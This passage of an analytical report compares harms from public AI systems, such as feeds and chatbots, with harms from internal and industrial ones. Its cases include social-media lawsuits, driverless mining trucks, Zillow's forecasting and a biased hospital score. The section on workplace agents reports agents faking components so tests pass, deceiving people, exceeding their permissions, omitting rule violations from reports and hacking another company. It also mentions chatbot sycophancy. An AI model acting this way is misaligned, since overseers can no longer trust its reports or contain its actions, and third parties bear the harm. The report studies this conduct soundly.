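Extending the limits in Meta's teen-use deal to TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat would address the problem that a company which restrains itself may lose users to one that doesn't. Researchers interviewed by Spangler (2026), in *TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat need to sign on to teen-use deal by Meta*, thought the limits would work only if those rivals joined. But even if every company joined, the new limits would only cap time, and no company would have to change what its default feed maximises.

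The arrangement gives the states a financial reason to pursue Meta's competitors. In *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, Keller (2026) found no precedent for a company paying officials a bounty to impose rules on its rivals. A month later, TikTok settled with Alabama for $116.2 million, plus $183.8 million if enough other states settle. Keller considers TikTok's promises about its product weaker than Meta's.

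According to Bansal and Hendrix, weaker deals could spread because a state that gives a rival better terms on comparable claims must also offer them to Meta. A new competitor could also undo the tighter limits, but only if it reached at least 5 million teenagers and they used it for at least 30 minutes a day for four months in a row.

### The suits against OpenAI

Lawsuits against assistants are at a much earlier stage. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe the eight October complaints, which are not independent pieces of evidence because they share lawyers and long identical passages.

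The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. They allege that ChatGPT has assisted with suicide and violence, given dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. They also point to its sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as signs that OpenAI set out to manipulate users, raise engagement and make people dependent.

Private plaintiffs make related claims in California. The advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners had filed a dozen complaints there before adding four more on 14 October. The courts have combined many of the earlier complaints into a single proceeding, No. 5431, and the group expects the new ones to join it.

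These are all allegations. OpenAI has acknowledged that its training made one GPT-4o update sycophantic, but that doesn't show that the company wanted dependent users. Discovery could settle whether it did by producing the reward weights, the usage figures that managers saw before each release, and any warnings they overrode.

The states could also win by showing that OpenAI's safety claims misled parents, which would not require the court to decide what ChatGPT was trained to maximise. A New Mexico jury penalised Meta on similar grounds.

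Section 230, a federal law, protects online services from liability for information that somebody else provides. This defence will probably help OpenAI less than Meta, because ChatGPT writes its own answers, whereas Meta's feeds show other people's posts.

The New Mexico order includes a finding about Meta's chatbots. Meta's lawyers expressed surprise that teenagers were not using the chatbots as intended. Judge Biedscheid answered that companies should expect users to behave mischievously or maliciously. He ordered Meta to prevent minors in the state from having romantic or sexualised conversations with its chatbots. This restricts the assistant's behaviour directly, regardless of how its reward model scores such conversations.

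### Action in Europe

European regulators can challenge a feed's design without proving that it injured a particular person. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, and to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. In 2024 the European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok and Meta that covered addictive design. In February 2026 it reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations broke the law. This finding is an accusation that TikTok can contest, so it is weaker evidence than a final decision. But it covers the recommendation system itself, which the American remedies mostly don't address.

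A Dutch court has already ordered a change to Meta's feeds under the same law. Particle.news' *Dutch Court Orders Meta To Offer Simple, Persistent Opt-Out From Profiled Feeds* reports that Facebook and Instagram had been switching users back to personalised recommendations after they chose another feed. The court called this a prohibited "dark pattern", a design that steers people away from their own choice. It ordered Meta to keep the user's choice when the app closes or pay fines of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. Meta said it would appeal. Like the American settlement, the order helps people who opt out but leaves the default feed unchanged.

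### Do the verdicts outrun the science?

Critics of the verdicts argue that nobody has established how much social media harms teenagers' mental health. Three experts testified for Meta in New Mexico that studies don't definitively show that social media causes such harm. Teenagers who are already depressed may spend more time online, and family trouble could cause both the depression and the heavy use. Scientific American notes evidence that young people who use social media in moderation have higher well-being than those who don't use it at all.

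The psychologist Jean Twenge, an expert for the state, testified that most studies following teenagers over time find that social media use leads to depression, and that people in experiments become less lonely and depressed when they cut back. Another of the state's experts, the psychiatrist Kimothi Cain, reported that social media played a significant role in the conditions of about 30% of the children her clinic treated. Clinical evidence like this is useful for understanding how harm happens, but it is weak evidence of how common harm is, because clinics don't see teenagers who are doing well.

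Zachary Ward, an expert in health science, estimated that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 has a mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. By his figures, these children make up 21% of all those in the age group with a concern. That implies that nearly half of the age group has one, so the definition must be broad.

Estimates of this kind often start from a standard formula:

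share of cases due to heavy use = s(R − 1) / (1 + s(R − 1))

Here *s* is the share of teenagers who are heavy users, and *R* is the factor by which heavy use multiplies their risk of the condition. In a 2023 state survey, students who used social media more than once an hour were 36% more likely than others to have symptoms of depression. Suppose a third of students use it that much. If heavy use causes the whole difference, it accounts for 11% of cases. If it causes half the difference, the figure is 6%, and if something else causes both the heavy use and the depression, the figure is zero. Ward used a more elaborate method, adjusting for other factors in the survey and drawing on stronger studies, and arrived at 26% for depression. But his answer also depends on how much of the link is causal, which the experts dispute.

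Biedscheid preferred the state's experts because they considered the evidence as a whole. He also applied a legal test that is easier to meet than many scientists' standard of proof. Under New Mexico's jury instructions, a cause need not be the only explanation for a harm, as long as it contributes and is a significant link. The plaintiffs' best reply to the critics is that courts must decide with the evidence available, and that a company shouldn't escape responsibility because poverty and family trouble also make teenagers unhappy.

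That reply is persuasive on whether Meta contributed to harm, especially given the company's own figures on late-night use, but less so on the size of the harm. The evidence on ranking is weaker still. Ward compared teenagers' lives with and without social media, but testing a claim about the objective requires comparing two versions of Instagram. His estimates also cover every platform, and a 2024 survey found that more American teenagers used YouTube (73%) and TikTok (57%) daily than Instagram (50%). Biedscheid reduced Meta's payment partly to reflect its market share.

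### The dispute over protected speech

The companies also argue that the cases threaten free expression. The First Amendment limits the government's power to control speech, and the companies consider choosing which posts to show a part of that speech. A Meta spokesperson told MediaPost that the Los Angeles plaintiff's theory was an improper attempt to get around both the First Amendment and Section 230 (*Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*). If platforms had to pay whenever a post upset someone, they would have good reason to remove lawful discussion of suicide or eating disorders, including helpful advice.

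The plaintiffs answer that they object to the product's design, not to anyone's opinions. Kuhl agreed that Section 230 doesn't cover the companies' design choices. The distinction between design and content is easy to apply to notifications, which arrive whatever the posts are about, but harder to apply to endless scrolling. Kaley's lawyers treated endless scrolling as a design fault. Biedscheid agreed that it helps make the platforms addictive, but thought it was too closely tied to how content is presented for him to restrict it.

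In a 2024 case about a dangerous challenge video, a federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own expressive activity, so Section 230 did not protect them. The ruling helps people who sue over recommendations, but it also gives companies a stronger argument that the First Amendment protects their ranking algorithms.

Settlements avoid this question. Keller argues that they let states obtain changes that a law could not constitutionally require, without giving affected users, including children, a real chance to object. Haley Hinkle of the children's advocacy group Fairplay disagrees and told Bansal and Hendrix that Meta had in effect admitted that the law can regulate its design. Keller has the better argument on this point, because a company can agree to restrictions that a government could not impose.

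## Case comparison: failures in internal and industrial systems

Each of the three public systems has a counterpart that the general public rarely encounters. Driverless trucks carry ore around mines, companies use forecasting software to decide what to buy, and AI agents (language models that carry out tasks with software tools) do office work. If a failure looks much the same in both settings, serving the public probably isn't the cause. The comparison is rough because a mine differs from a city in many other ways.

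### Haul trucks and driverless taxis

Driverless trucks are now common in mining. Komatsu, one of the main manufacturers, commissioned its 1,000th driverless truck in 2026, according to CCE Online News. MINE reports that more than 90% of Rio Tinto's trucks in the Pilbara region of Western Australia are driverless.

Site-wide systems at the mine handle part of the work that a robotaxi's software has to do alone. A control system gives each truck a route and a "permission line", the stretch of road it may use next. Drivers of other vehicles in the area see these lines on a screen, and a vehicle without the equipment needs an escort. A truck brakes if something enters its permission line.

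*Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023) reports 61 incidents with automated equipment in the Western Australian regulator's records from January 2010 to May 2021, 53 of them involving haul trucks. The most common kind was a person driving into a truck's permission line, which happened 18 times and led to seven collisions. Another ten trucks lost their grip on wet roads. None of the Western Australian summaries quoted in the study reports an injury.

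Judging by company figures, automation seems to have made the mines safer. At BHP's Jimblebar mine, haul truck incidents fell from 590 to 51 per million hours over the four years in which the company introduced driverless trucks. Rio Tinto recorded 0.27 near misses per million truck hours at its driverless sites and 2.76 at its other sites. A mine with 50 trucks, each working 6,000 hours a year, would have a near miss about every 14 months at the higher rate and every 12 years at the lower one. However, most of Rio Tinto's driverless sites are in Australia, and they may differ from the others in other ways too. We also can't compare these rates with Waymo's, because Waymo counts crashes per mile.

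In a 2014 accident at Jimblebar, a control room operator directed a truck to turn right and loop round to an excavator. According to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, the loop existed in the control system, but nobody had marked the junction on the ground. The driver of an oncoming water cart did not know the truck would turn, and the two vehicles collided.

In 2019 two trucks stopped after losing their wireless link, and two workers went to recover them. Instructions to deactivate nearby vehicles in the control system then removed the virtual safety bubble that was holding the trucks in place. The trucks drove forward as the workers tried to board, according to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286*. The haulage system had worked as designed, but the trucks did not detect that someone was about to board.

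A collision the same year at a coal mine in New South Wales was closer to a fault in the objective. A semi-automated dozer reversed into an excavator that had strayed into its working area. The dozer had not reached its programmed coordinates, so it kept reversing and hit the excavator several more times, stopping after about 14 seconds. No collision avoidance system was running, and the trainee supervising three machines was busy with a fault on another dozer. The excavator's operator was unhurt.

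Mines also face the false-alarm problem that Uber's engineers had before the Tempe crash. Jimblebar's trucks couldn't tell tumbleweed from a vehicle, and some slid out of their lanes after suddenly detecting an object. But the site is fenced, nobody sits in the trucks, and the drivers nearby are trained, so a mine can tolerate more unnecessary hard braking than a taxi company can. Its engineers can therefore make the trucks more cautious.

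A mine can also change how people behave around the machine by marking the junction and retraining the water cart drivers, whereas a taxi company cannot train every child who might run into the road. Training does not prevent every collision, though. In 2016 another water cart driver saw a truck on the screen, judged that there was room to pass, and collided with it. WorkSafe WA's *Health and Safety Bulletin No. 9* lists poor compliance with the rules for entering active mining areas, including those with autonomous vehicles, among the factors behind traffic accidents at the state's mines.

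Machines are easier to stop in industrial systems than in public ones. In 2018 workers saw a driverless drill rig coming up behind a crewed one and called the control room, which stopped the driverless rig about 15 metres away. Mines have often suspended their whole driverless fleet after an accident. Austin's school district had no control room it could call to stop Waymo's cars when they passed its school buses.

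### Zillow's house prices

The American property company Zillow ran a service that bought, renovated and resold homes, relying on forecasts of their sale prices. In the third quarter of 2021, it bought 9,680 homes, sold 3,032 and lost about $304 million (Michigan Public, 2021), or about $31,000 for each home it bought.

In October Zillow stopped signing contracts for the rest of the year, at first blaming a backlog of renovations, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021). About two weeks later it decided to close the service, explaining that house prices had proved far less predictable than it expected (Zillow, 2021). It had difficulty forecasting prices six months or more ahead, according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*.

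A home-buying company can lose money even if its forecasts are right on average, because sellers choose which offers to accept. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of a company's offers are $20,000 too high and half are $20,000 too low. If sellers accept 80% of the high offers and 20% of the low ones, the company overpays by an average of $12,000 per house it buys. Zillow did not give this as its reason, but any company that buys on forecasts faces the problem.

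Zillow's software malfunctioned, and the company noticed because the loss appeared in its own accounts. If Zillow had instead earned a fee each time someone else bought a house at its forecast price, the same errors would have cost the buyers money. Zillow's income would have kept rising as long as buyers trusted the company.

A feed that sells advertising is closer to this second arrangement, because it still earns revenue when users regret the evening they spent on it. Facebook's record fits the comparison. The company corrected a loss of users much sooner than it stopped rewarding angry reactions.

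Zillow's losses also affected its employees. The company cut a quarter of its staff, at least 1,600 people, and probably few of them had any say in the forecasts. Some homeowners gained from the errors because Zillow paid them more than their houses were worth.

### The hospital score that used cost for need

American hospitals run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complicated illnesses. Many select patients using commercial software that scores each person's likely needs. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million people a year. These systems are internal because hospital staff use them and patients never see their scores.

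*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) examined a widely used score at a large hospital. Patients in the top 3% automatically entered the enrolment process for a care programme. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the share of Black patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%.

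The software predicted what each patient would cost the following year, as a proxy for how much care they would need. It did not use race. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had more trouble getting care. Even accurate cost predictions therefore underestimated how much care Black patients needed relative to White patients.

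The researchers then trained three new models on the same data, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

| What the model predicts | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
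| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those the model selected, and the model still identified many patients with high costs. A hospital that checked only whether predicted costs matched actual costs would have found nothing wrong with the original score. Similarly, a company that checks only whether its feed predicts clicks accurately can fail to notice that clicks are the wrong thing to predict.

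Doctors made the final decision on many patients, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected from picking at random among people with similar scores. Chance could easily explain that difference. Picking the people with the most predicted illness would have raised the share to 26.9%.

Predicting cost was an understandable choice, since the programmes exist partly to save money and the rest of the industry did the same. UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum made the software, defended it, according to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). The day after the study came out, New York's regulators sent the company a letter telling it to show that the software was not biased or stop using it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth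 algorithm after racial bias claims*.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It also worked with the researchers to test a score that combined health with cost. Black patients had been sicker than White patients with the same score, and the new score reduced that gap by 84%. Obermeyer and colleagues describe a plan to build the new score into later versions, but do not report that this was done.

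This software harmed patients even though it didn't serve the public directly. Patients couldn't see the score, and the harm did not show up in the measures that the hospital and the manufacturer watched. The remedy was cheap, so we can't tell from this case what the manufacturer would have done if a fairer score had lost it customers. Facebook faced that kind of choice when its staff proposed changes that might reduce interactions.

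### Agents at work

Companies train consumer assistants partly on approval, while agents used at work usually have to finish a task or pass a test. Approval and passed tests are both proxies for the intended result. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes agents that had to get software running when a required component was missing. Some wrote a substitute that let the tests pass without the real component. Telling the agents not to do this made it less common but did not stop it. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), where agents repair faults in computer systems, some aimed to pass the check with a temporary recovery instead of a lasting repair.

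Such behaviour also occurs outside benchmarks. The *Progress Report* (2026) by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, covers the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. On hard tasks, these agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. Some of the evidence came from METR's own tests. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power.

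In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 open models in simulated workplaces, using 97 situations in which the agent could not complete the task without breaking a rule. In some runs they told the agent to see the job through and sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early. The table gives the share of runs in which agents broke the rule.

| Where the agent found the rule | No pressure to finish | Pressure to finish |
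|---|---|---|
| In the user's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

In 98% of the cases in which agents broke a document's rule under pressure, the rule had appeared in their results before they first used a work tool. Their final reports often omitted the violation. The violation rate for document rules under pressure ranged from 1% for one model to 90% for another, so a much safer agent was feasible.

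The gap between the two rows matters for people outside the company. The user gives the instructions, but the documents often protect other people, such as customers who have asked not to be contacted or patients who have withdrawn from a study. If an agent follows its user closely but neglects the documents, some of the harm from its mistakes will fall on those people. An assistant that flatters its user during a quarrel can similarly harm the other person.

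These rates come from situations built to force a conflict, so they are weak evidence of how often agents break rules in real offices. Lee and colleagues also changed the agents' instructions, not their training, so the results don't show what the models had learned to maximise. Results from other tests vary just as widely. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li (2025) gave 12 models a performance target and found that they broke ethical, legal or safety constraints in between 0% and 62.8% of cases.

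A bad software repair is easier to discover than bad personal advice, because a colleague can check later whether the software still runs. But AI systems used internally can also cause damage outside the company. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents jointly hacked another company, Hugging Face, over several days in July 2026.

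### Seven differences and their exceptions

The table sets out how internal and industrial systems tend to differ from public ones in these cases, with an exception to each.

| | Internal or industrial | Public | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost | Mostly the company and its staff | Mostly users and bystanders | The hospital score harmed patients |
| Who notices | Staff, from accounts, logs or a stopped machine | Often outsiders, such as auditors | Outside researchers found the hospital bias |
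| Who can stop the system | Supervisors on site, or managers | The company, or a regulator or court | The dozer's supervisor was watching another machine |
| How varied the people are | Mostly trained adults | Anyone, including children | The hospital had patients of many kinds |
| Whether they can leave | Workers, by changing jobs | Users can, bystanders can't | House sellers could refuse Zillow's offer |
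| Whether their behaviour feeds back into training | Seldom | Often, in feeds and assistants | The hospital score learned from past spending |
| How fast repair comes | Days or weeks | Months or years | OpenAI withdrew its flattering model within days |

The hospital score is an exception in almost every row. Its fault went unnoticed until outsiders found it in data that was already several years old, and patients could hardly avoid a score they didn't know about. We therefore learn less from knowing that a system is internal than from knowing whom its mistakes harm and whether the company can see those mistakes.

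That grouping better matches how quickly the failures were fixed. Zillow and Facebook acted within weeks or months when they were losing money or users. The hospital bias and the angry reactions hurt other people, and both lasted for years. ChatGPT's flattery also affected users, but it was so obvious that OpenAI could hardly miss it. These are only a handful of cases, though, and an explanation made to fit them afterwards will naturally match them well.

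Leaving is in some ways harder for people who work around industrial systems than for people who use public ones. A miner who dislikes working near driverless trucks has to give up a wage to avoid them, while someone who dislikes Instagram can delete it. But miners have other protection because they can organise, while people who use a feed seldom have a union to speak for them. In August 2025 the union at BHP's Escondida copper mine in Chile made public two accidents with driverless trucks. *Escondida mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents*, by Cambero, Siniawski and colleagues, reports BHP's reply that one accident had happened months earlier, that nobody had been exposed in the other, and that the company had trained more than 4,800 workers.

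Feeds and assistants differ from robotaxis in how directly people's reactions affect training, as much as public systems differ from internal ones. A user's angry reply can change what a feed shows next, but a pedestrian's annoyance does not directly change a taxi's cost function. The hospital score may also have had a feedback loop, since a patient who gets less care this year will tend to cost less and so score lower next year, but the study did not test for this.

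The last row combines stopping a system with repairing it. Mines can halt their trucks in moments, yet people were still driving into the trucks' paths five years after the Jimblebar collision. Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after their software update. Zillow left the business without ever repairing its forecasts. A company is much less likely to leave a business when the harmful system is its main source of income.

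### Failures that never become public

Zillow's losses are well known because it had to report them to its shareholders. A privately owned company with the same bad forecasts could have closed the service without explaining why. Companies told METR about some of their agents' misbehaviour only in private, so a count of published incidents would omit them.

Mining records have similar gaps. Haight and Burgess-Limerick looked for incident reports around the world but found detailed ones only from Australian regulators, although 56% of the automated fleets they knew of in 2022 were in other countries. A search of nearly 92,000 American mining incidents from 2010 to 2020 found none that involved automated mining equipment, but this may be only because few American mines had such equipment. Even in Australia, Jimblebar's own logs covered a wider range of incidents than the mine had to report.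 After an accident at the Goonyella mine, the Western Australian regulator said it did not have enough information to reach any conclusions, according to Australia's Mining Monthly.

Gaps like these can reverse a comparison. Suppose outsiders learn of half of all failures in public systems but only one in 20 in internal ones. If they know of ten of each, there were actually 20 public failures and 200 internal ones.

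The missing cases probably also differ from the known ones. Staff may fix many small faults before anyone outside hears of them, in which case internal systems recover even faster than the table suggests. Other faults may persist because nobody has looked for them. Researchers found the hospital bias because they could compare the scores with the same patients' medical records, and few companies give outsiders that kind of access.
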